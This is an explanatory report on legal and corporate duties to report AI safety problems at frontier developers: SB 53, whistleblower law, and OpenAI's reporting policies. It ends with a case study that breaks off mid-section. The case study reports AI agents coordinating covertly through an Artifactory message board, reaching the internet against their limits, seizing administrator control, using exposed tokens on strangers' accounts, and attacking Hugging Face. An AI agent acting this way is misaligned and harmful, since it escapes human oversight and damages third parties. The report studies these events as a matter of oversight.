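# Internal duties to report safety problems at frontier AI developers, and whether they encourage or discourage investigation

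## What a duty to report is, and why knowing can be costly

A duty to report is an obligation to pass on a suspected problem, backed by a penalty for keeping quiet. Inside a company, employees usually report the problem to a manager, who reports it to executives or the board. Passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it is called escalation.

Such duties are now under discussion for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. (California's SB 53, a 2025 law on these companies, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.) *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that frontier developers have the fullest information about what their models can do and what might go wrong with them. Their staff will probably see a warning sign before any regulator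 does. Lawmakers have been debating stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached the open internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The test runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. She notices in the logs that the agent has fetched a page from an outside website. It did no harm that she can see. Someone may have set up the sandbox badly, or the agent may have found a way out. Whether she has to tell anyone depends on which rules apply to her.

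### A right to speak and two duties

An employee who has only a right to report a safety problem may report it or stay silent, and the company may not punish her for reporting it. People usually call this whistleblower protection, which Bommasani and colleagues define as legal safeguards against retaliation for those who report misconduct or other wrongdoing.

SB 53 created a right of this type. Under the section it added to California's Labor Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from disclosing certain information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or retaliate against her for doing so. The employee needs "reasonable cause" for her belief. For reports of catastrophic risk, the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing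 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, but the provision does not penalize employees who don't report.

Many older rights to report cover only violations of the law, Bommasani and colleagues note, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in June 2024. Ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

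A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who disclose security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it is still pending. The bill would strengthen the engineer's right to report without requiring the engineer to do so.

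Company policies can have the same permissive grammar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one under which "any employee can raise concerns" about violations and the company will investigate them. (It gives that policy 25% for speak-up culture, because the text guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.)

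An engineer who has a duty to report, not just a right to, commits a breach by staying silent. Her employer may discipline her for it or, if the duty is in a statute, the state may penalise her. Some countries have turned the right to report into an obligation for certain groups, typically public officials, according to the anti-corruption centre U4. In the United States, rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, require lawyers to report possible wrongdoing "up the ladder" inside the company. When the rules were proposed, critics warned that employees would stop confiding in company lawyers. A commentary on FindLaw dismissed the worry, but the same worry arises about reporting duties more generally.

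A company's duty to report to government is different again, because it applies to the company as a legal person and may not apply to the engineer at all. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 requires a developer to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of a qualifying incident, such as loss of control or malicious misuse, and within 24 hours if the risk is imminent. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All fifty states require notice of certain data breaches.

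A company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific trigger, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A trigger is the fact or state of mind that starts a duty or its deadline. The engineer's agent, which got out during a test and hurt nobody, may well be such a case.

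These rules should be kept distinct, because a company can owe the state a report within 15 days while no rule obliges an engineer to tell her manager about the problem. LawAI observes that SB 53 lets employees go to the authorities when they believe their employer has failed to report a critical safety incident. This narrows the gap, but it too is a right rather than a duty.

### The steps a warning has to get through

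Whichever rule applies, a warning has to get through several steps before anyone acts on it, and it can die at each of them.

1. Someone sees a sign. The engineer noticed the outside connection because the sandbox logs network traffic and because she happened to read the log. If the company records nothing, or records everything and gives nobody the job of reading it, the process ends here.
2. She judges it. A stray connection might be a misconfigured server or the start of something serious, and a tired person with a deadline will lean towards the boring explanation. A vague trigger makes this easier. If the rule applies to "significant" events, it misses whatever the observer files as minor.
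3. She passes it on. Fear stops people here, and contracts can too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, Sayidali and colleagues recount (the company backed down after press coverage). Nor does a reporting channel guarantee reports. Ames and Jamal (2026), in *The Whistleblowing Paradox*, describe a financial firm where hardly anyone used the anonymous reporting system eighteen months after its launch, although executives had endorsed it, while an audit found misconduct that staff should have flagged much earlier.
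4. A recipient investigates. That person may lack the time, the technical skill or access to the logs, or may run the very project in question. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes one remedy: internal auditors, who check a company's own controls, could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and take the case to the board.
5. A leader decides. She can stop the test, order a repair, warn other teams or carry on. The news may reach her late, softened or not at all, and the same 2023 paper argues that boards need independent information because senior managers can know things that directors do not. She may also hear everything and prefer the launch date.
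6. An outside body may hear of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside developers, suggests a ladder that runs from a designated senior safety employee to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to government. The outside rungs may be hard to build, it adds, while such assessments remain voluntary.

### Knowing, and preferring not to know

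Once the engineer speaks up, other people know what she knows, and their knowledge has legal consequences. The law also recognises several states of mind short of actual knowledge.

Actual knowledge means that a person in fact knew something. The engineer has it once she reads the log. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who would have had it if they had taken reasonable care. Suppose an automatic alert about the connection sits unopened in her manager's inbox for a month. He did not know about the connection, but a careful manager would have, so a court may treat him as though he did.

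Willful blindness means believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. For example, an executive who suspects that agents are escaping the sandbox might order network logging switched off so that nobody can be sure. The law often treats this as knowledge. Willful ignorance is broader and covers any choice not to learn something, whether or not the law punishes it. An executive who never asks how well the sandbox works, because the answer might delay a release, is willfully ignorant but may not be legally liable. Judges have developed detailed tests for telling these states of mind apart and for deciding when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

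Someone might choose to stay ignorant partly because of how liability works. If the agent later damages a stranger's server, knowledge-based liability makes the company responsible only if it knew of the problem, so the engineer's email to her manager could decide the case. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew or how careful it was. This removes only part of the incentive to stay ignorant, for a reason that economists of corporate crime worked out in the 1990s.

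### Two predictions

People disagree about what a duty to report does to a company's willingness to find things out.

The optimistic prediction is that a clear duty brings hidden problems to people who then investigate them. An employee who speaks up bears the burden herself, while the benefit goes mostly to others, so she will often stay silent if she has the choice. Under a duty to report, silence has consequences for her too. The duty also makes reporting easier to justify to her colleagues, because she is following a rule rather than picking a fight. Once a report is on file, a manager will find it awkward to do nothing.

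One argument for a duty to report is that companies can otherwise keep what they know about a risk to themselves, as ExxonMobil did. Bommasani and colleagues recount that its researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while its public statements called such projections uncertain or speculative. For AI, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) predicts, partly by analogy with aviation, healthcare and finance, that compulsory reporting to outsiders could deter developers from rushing at the expense of safety, and that scrutiny would push the less cautious ones to invest more in safety. There is more direct evidence from a 2022 fraud survey cited by U4, which found that organisations with reporting hotlines detected fraud faster and lost less to it. But a hotline lets people report without requiring them to, and firms that install one may be better run in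 other ways.

The pessimistic prediction is that a duty to report discourages investigation, starting with the company's leaders. Once an executive receives a report, she legally knows about the problem and must act on it, disclose it, or explain later why she did neither. If she expects this, she can protect herself in advance by funding less monitoring, giving evaluators narrower questions and encouraging staff to phone instead of write. This doesn't require anyone to plan a cover-up, and each choice can pass for thrift or focus.

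The economic version of the argument goes back to Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a worked example. A company is strictly liable for its employees' misconduct and pays a fine F for each offence that the authorities detect. Without monitoring, five employees offend and the chance of detection is 1/5. With monitoring, only three offend, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2. The expected fines are:

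- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring

Monitoring prevents two out of five offences but leaves the company worse off, and a larger fine increases that loss. This is why strict liability does not fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. The company is liable whether or not it knew about an offence, but monitoring makes it more likely that the fine will be enforced.

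A company's findings can be used against it even if it doesn't volunteer them, because prosecutors can subpoena its records. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own trading records, documents and taped telephone calls gave the government evidence against it. From a lawyer's point of view, this risk is a fairly good reason to keep fewer recordings. Hamdani and Klement make the related argument that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as accountancies, might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct.

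It is less clear how much of this applies to the engineer's case. Arlen and Kraakman chose their numbers to make a point, and they accept that a company will do some monitoring where it deters enough misconduct. Their model is also mainly about employees who break rules on purpose and fear punishment. With a leaky sandbox, the main benefit of looking is that the developer can find the hole and close it before anything worse gets out. That should make looking more attractive than it is in the example, unless closing the hole means holding back a valuable release.

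Both predictions can be right, because reporting existing information is different from producing new information. As Arlen and Kraakman note, a company can report only what it has detected, whether through monitoring, investigation or luck. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about transparency, noting that developers can disclose only what they know. A duty to report might well have forced ExxonMobil to disclose its climate models, but the company might not have paid for them if it had known it would have to hand them over.

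A hypothetical example shows how the effects combine. Suppose the developer's monitoring turns up 100 suspicious signs a year and staff report 40 of them to leaders. A new duty to report doubles that share to 80%. If the monitoring stays the same, leaders now hear of 80 signs. If leaders respond to the duty by cutting monitoring in half, it turns up 50 signs and staff report 40, so leaders hear of no more signs than before even though the reporting rate has doubled.

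Different people also control reporting and investigating. The engineer decides whether to pass on what she saw in the log, but the people who set budgets decide whether the log will exist next year, how long the tests will run and what the evaluators will look for. A duty to report what one has seen does not oblige them to fund investigation. That would take a separate duty to investigate, which obliges a company to look for problems or to follow up signs of them.

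## What staff at frontier developers must report, and what they only may report

California's SB 53, the law that deals most directly with staff at frontier developers, does not require the engineer to tell anyone about the page her agent fetched. The EU's whistleblower rules don't either, nor would a bill pending in Congress. If she has a duty to report, it comes from her employer. But OpenAI, which has published the most detailed reporting policy of any frontier developer, mostly asks and encourages staff to report rather than requiring it.

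A lot depends on small words like "may" and "shall", and on whether anything happens to an employee who keeps quiet.

### SB 53: "shall" for the company, "may" for the employee

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its employee provisions in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code. The chapter uses "shall" to ban developers from silencing or punishing covered employees. Employees "may" call the Attorney General's hotline, disclose information anonymously inside the company, and ask a court for an injunction if the company punishes them.

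The section does not require employees to report, although one phrase could suggest that it does. Developers must notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities under this section", but the two ways of giving notice that the section describes (a workplace poster or a yearly letter) mention only rights. A court would therefore have very little basis for finding a duty to report. The penalties also fit this reading. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident to the state or breaks its own published safety framework, while an employee who does not report faces no penalty.

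She has a right to report violations of SB 53's transparency rules and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

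The engineer's agent may have evaded control, which is the kind of event the first part covers. But it is hard to reasonably believe, from one fetched web page, that more than 50 people could die. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage reporting, because the risks are new and nobody can calculate them well. It adds that, read literally, the threshold would exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

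The second part may serve her better. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her employer promised in its framework to run agent tests without internet access, the stray connection could be evidence of a violation. An older, more general section of the Labor Code would then protect any employee, whatever their job, who reported it to the authorities or to a superior. Her protection could therefore depend on how specific the framework's commitments are.

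### Who counts as a covered employee

Only "covered employees", the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, have the right to report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. According to LawAI, this definition could be read broadly to include everyone who works on information security, because unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) can be a critical safety incident. It could also be read to include only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI leans towards the broad reading but thinks a court may have to decide.

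The California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" twice, and the difference supports the broad reading. In the part on what companies must report to the state, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, while in the part on employees, property damage is enough. The engineer's security colleagues may therefore have a right to speak about a danger even if the company would have no duty to report the resulting harm as an incident.

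Contractors have none of these protections unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a serious gap because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Outside firms that evaluate models have no protection under SB 53 either.

The law also covers only some companies. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two that were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI. The internal channel is compulsory only for large developers, which must also have annual revenue above $500 million, and only OpenAI counted as one. This list is probably out of date by now.

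### The anonymous channel

The "reasonable internal process" that a large developer must provide for anonymous reports has to work roughly like this:

1. The employee submits her concern. She needs only to believe in good faith that it indicates a catastrophic danger of the kind described above or a violation of SB 53.
2. Every month, the company tells her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
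3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the sharing requirement does not apply to that person.

The quarterly step is the part of the chapter most relevant to whether leaders can avoid learning about problems. Directors who receive the file would find it hard to claim later that nobody told them, though how courts treat what directors know is a separate matter. But the file contains only what employees chose to disclose, and a disclosure can be three months old before the board sees it.

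The exception for accused executives removes the company's obligation to send them the disclosure but does not forbid anyone to send it. An executive who runs a dangerous project but has not been accused of anything will still receive it.

The rule also sets no standard for the investigation. The company has to report monthly on the investigation's status, which presupposes that there is one, but a developer could technically comply with a short, superficial investigation.

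LawAI also points out that it is easier to qualify to use the channel than to be protected afterwards. The engineer can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but to win a retaliation claim under SB 53 she needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reported, which is a harder test. Suppose she honestly fears that the agent could cause a catastrophe but has only one odd log entry to go on. She can use the channel, but if her name then leaks and her manager demotes her, she may have no claim under the new provisions. Her name might well leak, because few people may have had access to that log and SB 53 does not explicitly bar the company from trying to work out who wrote the report.

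If an employee does meet the test, the burden of proof in court favors her. She has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Retaliation is very hard to establish without a rule like this. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

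The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, under an older part of the Labor Code that SB 53 did not change. That is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. LawAI acknowledges that a lawsuit by the employee could deter a company more, because the employee can seek damages and an injunction.

### LawAI's main criticism

LawAI mainly objects that SB 53 makes an unclearly defined group of employees responsible for disclosing catastrophic risks, when the company should be responsible. A developer that discovers a specific and substantial danger to the public does not have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Employees in that group may report the danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they are willing to take the risk.

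Employees are allowed to stay silent, so "responsibility" here should not be read as a legal duty. If anything, that makes the criticism stronger, because neither the company nor the employee has a duty to disclose the danger, and the state may never hear of it.

Large developers must, however, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But these rules cover assessments that the company has carried out. If the engineer's log entry is never included in one, it reaches the state only if someone decides to send it.

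LawAI still thinks the law is a great improvement and lists many advantages. All employees can now report a developer for breaking its own safety framework or for misleading the public about it, which no earlier law allowed. Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk before anyone has broken a law. They tend to understand the risk best, so their reports should be well informed. They can report to a superior, a colleague with the expertise to judge the problem, or the authorities. The anonymous channel shows the board what worries the staff, and the monthly updates let a reporter see whether anyone is acting and go elsewhere if not.

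LawAI also lists a subtler benefit. If a developer reports an incident to the state without telling its staff, a worried employee may report the company to the Attorney General for concealing it. The developer can avoid this by telling staff what it has reported, so it has a small incentive, unusual in this field, to share knowledge internally.

All of this helps employees who have already decided to speak up, but SB 53 does not penalize those who ignore a problem.

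### Europe, other states and Congress

European law protects more people. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members and volunteers. LawAI notes that the directive covers family members too, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

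The directive may also protect a worker in the EU who goes public, for instance by talking to a journalist, if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also be protected if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent, that involving the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that someone would destroy the evidence. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. However, the European protection concerns breaches of EU law, so it may not cover a danger that involves no such breach. According to Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, the EU's AI Act also requires whistleblower protections.

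None of this compels a worker to report. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models takes a similar approach, counting yearly reminders about whistleblower protection and the absence of retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture at participating companies.

New York's existing whistleblower law is broader than California's general provision in two ways that LawAI considers important for AI. It covers contractors, and it protects people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The danger can be significant harm to a single person, which the engineer would find much easier to show than a threat to 50 lives. This law, too, protects people who report but doesn't require them to.

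New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and Congress may override them along with California's. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a federal package would override state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report safety incidents. Its sponsor hopes for a hearing in November 2026. General employment law would probably survive such a package. But an override could narrow what California employees may report without changing the Labor Code, because they can report violations of SB 53 only while it imposes duties on companies.

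The Senate has referred the pending federal bill aimed at employees, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill's stated purpose, "to prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers", fairly describes its scope. According to The Legal 500, it would cover current and former employees, and its protection of contractors would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for contract red-teamers. It offers no financial reward for reporting.

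### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

A duty to report could most easily come from company policy, since an employer can require things of its staff that no statute does. OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one that uses less forceful verbs.

In the earlier version, OpenAI (2024) wrote that staff "have a responsibility to speak up if they suspect or observe misconduct", which is close to a duty. In the newer version, OpenAI keeps the word "responsibility" in a heading, but the sentence underneath reads "we ask you to raise it". OpenAI uses firmer wording in a later passage, where it writes "We expect you to tell us" about conduct that might violate company policies.

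That firmer sentence applies to misconduct. The policy has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI asks staff to raise these concerns when they "are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration" and need further attention. So the expectation to report is weakest for the kind of problem the engineer found.

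If she discovers that a colleague deliberately opened the sandbox to the internet to save time, OpenAI expects her to report it, because bypassing access controls is on the list of misconduct. If the agent found a gap and nobody did anything wrong on purpose, the case is probably more alarming, but it counts as an AI Safety Concern. OpenAI does not ask her to do anything more about it if her team is already discussing it.

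The same division runs through breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. Failure to comply with the framework appears among the examples of AI Safety Concerns, but an intentional violation of a company safety policy is misconduct. An engineer reading a log will often have no idea whether anyone meant it. (OpenAI does tell staff who are unsure whether something amounts to misconduct to report it anyway.)

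OpenAI expects more of managers, who are to "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways". Once an engineer tells her manager about a problem, he is the one mainly expected to pass the warning on. This is the clearest expectation in the policy that anyone will report problems to those above them, but it depends on someone telling the manager first.

The two kinds of report also lead to different inquiries. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may then close the matter or take it to senior leaders or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this process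 "is not considered a formal investigation in nature" and sets no deadlines for it.

The difference makes some sense because researchers at a frontier developer constantly argue about model behaviour, and it would be absurd to treat every disagreement as an accusation. OpenAI says that such concerns take a lot of context to judge and that people can disagree about them in good faith. But a review of who decided what can finish without anyone learning how the agent got out. This approach also fits poorly with SB 53, which requires monthly updates on the "investigation" of a disclosure made through the anonymous channel.

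In the 2024 version, OpenAI also asked staff who raised concerns not to conduct their own review, because doing so might compromise the company's. This makes sense for fraud, where an employee's inquiries can tip off the suspect, but less sense for a leaky sandbox, where the engineer may be best able to find the leak. The main text of the 2026 policy does not include this request.

### How outsiders rate the policy

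The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, reviewed both versions. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges the new one the most comprehensive at any frontier company and reports that OpenAI significantly or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. AIWI had discussed its findings with OpenAI, which said that a revision was already under way. AIWI was pleased that Compliance now coordinates reports instead of the legal department, whose lawyers owe their loyalty to the company.

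It also compared the text with SB 53 and found several commitments missing:

- monthly updates to the person who reported
- quarterly summaries for officers and directors
- the yearly notice of employees' rights
- a separate route for complaints about senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of these things in practice, as AIWI acknowledges. But an employee deciding whether to trust the channel has only the text to go on, and she would need these details to know whether her warning will reach the board. OpenAI appears to go further than the law on one point. It does not restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees, so the engineer does not have to work out whether she is one.

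AIWI's harder criticism is about enforcement. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss staff for almost any lawful reason, and their contracts often state that company policies do not limit this. A promise not to retaliate may therefore add little to the protection a statute already guarantees. AIWI cites research that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. That doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier, since most people probably raise a problem at work first. But the Supreme Court has held that the main federal law protecting those who report securities violations does not cover employees who complain only inside the company. California's rules do protect internal reports, so how much the engineer risks by going to her manager first depends partly on where she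 works and what she reports.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in a notice accompanying the new policy that staff still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI stresses that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other legal violations and misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI reviewed this one. Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it, which is more than SB 53 offers them. People can report anonymously through an outside company's software.

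In a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that has since been replaced, Anthropic commits to a process through which staff "may anonymously notify" the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, of potential noncompliance. This wording allows staff to report but doesn't require them to. An employee who sees a danger that the policy didn't anticipate may also have no noncompliance to report.

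As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI. Their staff may still have strict duties under internal rules or codes of conduct, but job applicants and legislators cannot compare those rules with OpenAI's. AIWI doubts that the unpublished systems are stronger.

The table sets out the main rights and expectations.

| Rule or policy | Who it covers | What they report | To whom | Wording for staff | Penalty for silence |
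|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic danger | Covered employees | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague able to investigate | "may" | None |
| California's general whistleblower provision | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government, superior, or colleague able to investigate | Protection only | None |
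| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of EU law | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Protection only | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | AI security vulnerabilities and violations | Federal authorities or superiors | Protection only | None |
| OpenAI, misconduct | All personnel | Possible breaches of law or policy | Manager, Compliance, Legal, HR, anonymous line and others | "we ask", "We expect" | None stated |
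| OpenAI, AI safety | All personnel | Concerns that normal discussion is not resolving | Normal business channels, then Compliance or anonymous line | "we ask" | None stated |
| OpenAI, managers | Managers | Issues that staff raise | Appropriate reporting pathway | "expected to" escalate | None stated |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Employees, board members, apparently some partners | Suspected noncompliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | "may" | Permission only |

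### When a code of conduct creates a real duty

OpenAI threatens discipline for retaliation but states no penalty for failing to report a problem. As an at-will employer, it hardly needs to state one. If the engineer hid the stray connection and the agent later broke into another company, OpenAI could dismiss her without citing the Raising Concerns Policy. Her job might also require her to write up whatever her tests find, in which case leaving out the connection would mean she hadn't done her job.

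So the employee may have something like a duty in practice, though a badly defined one. To create a real duty, a code of conduct would have to specify what she must report clearly enough that she could apply it to a log entry, and make clear that the company will discipline people who don't report. A rule such as "Report any outbound connection from a sealed test within 24 hours, or face discipline" would meet both requirements. "If something feels off, speak up" leaves her guessing which failures to report her employer will later decide to punish. The vagueness also favours the employer, because it can punish her for failing to meet the expectation, while she may be unable to enforce its promise to protect her.

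SB 53 may even discourage developers from including a mandatory reporting rule in their published frameworks. A large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework required staff to report every sandbox escape and one engineer didn't, the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to comply with its framework. It is uncertain whether that argument would win, and the company could answer that it had promised only to have the rule. Still, a cautious lawyer drafting the framework has a reason to write that staff "may" report rather than that they "must".

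## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack

In late May 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. Two more warnings followed in late June and early July, and staff looked into both. The attack still happened, peaking between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not realize its own agents were responsible until July 20.

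Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, gives a timeline and describes how staff responded, but it deals mainly with technical lessons and gives few details about the people who handled the warnings. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that week, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). An admission that staff saw a warning and carried on is fairly credible because it hurts the company, but a statement that leaders did not know something helps it and so deserves more caution.

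### Employees who warned about monitoring

Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story from September 2026. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months but the company dismissed them or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues.

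The employees took their warnings directly to people with the authority to act, so a duty to report would have changed nothing here.

This episode is the closest the affair comes to avoidance. If the employees' account is right, the executives heard that OpenAI could not see enough of what its models were doing, and they declined to monitor them more closely because that would take time. That is willful ignorance in the broad sense, but not necessarily willful blindness, because the executives may honestly have thought the existing monitoring was good enough. The story gives no detail on how specific the warnings were, and a vague complaint about monitoring is much easier to dismiss than a log that shows an agent on the internet.

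### May 26: a team sees agents on the internet

The agents began contacting each other after OpenAI's staff "accidentally forgot" to upload a file that one task needed. *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face*, by Eastland, reports this from a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. On May 12, an agent that could not finish the task left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents, asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board.

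By May 26, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read on the board. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board at about that time, and also saw that agents had internet access they weren't allowed. So one team had seen both of the things that later made the attack possible. OpenAI did not identify the team or say what it did next or whether it told anyone.

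A clear duty to escalate would probably have mattered most at this point. A rule that staff must report any disallowed internet connection within 24 hours would have required the team to report what it saw, even if it thought the incident was minor. But under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, a team that discussed the matter and went back to work could reasonably think it had complied.

On the same day in late May, agents in an unrelated research workload found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The agents used them to create files and a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but a check of the research environment's outgoing traffic that week might have revealed that agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts.

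The evidence points more to a missing reporting channel than to avoidance. OpenAI later wrote that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and promised to create an escalation protocol for such behavior. A researcher who saw the message board in May might not have known whether it was a security incident, a safety concern or a curiosity.

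Familiarity may also have played a part. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a long-standing problem it constantly works on. Staff who often see models cheat could easily have taken the internet access for another routine case.

### June 27: on-call staff let the test continue

A month later, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert, so nobody had to decide whether to speak up. Agents were scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

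Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before. According to OpenAI, responders found evidence of this only on July 5, more than a week later. In their June inquiry, they identified the message board but missed the most serious thing the agents had done.

This looks like misjudgment, since the alert worked and people investigated, but someone then made a decision that turned out badly. The mistake is easy to understand because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities, so hostile-looking traffic was to be expected. It is unclear whether the responders knew about the internet access in May. If they didn't, they were judging one odd event without knowing there had been two.

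The effect of a duty to escalate would have depended on what triggered it. If the rule covered "serious" incidents, the on-call staff would have used their own judgment and reached the same answer. If it required them to refer any unauthorized coordination between agents to a senior person, that person would have made the decision. She might have asked whether anyone had seen the message board before, but she might also have worried about the release date, as the executives in the email exchange did, and let the test run.

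### July 4 to 7: leaders learn about a hacked server

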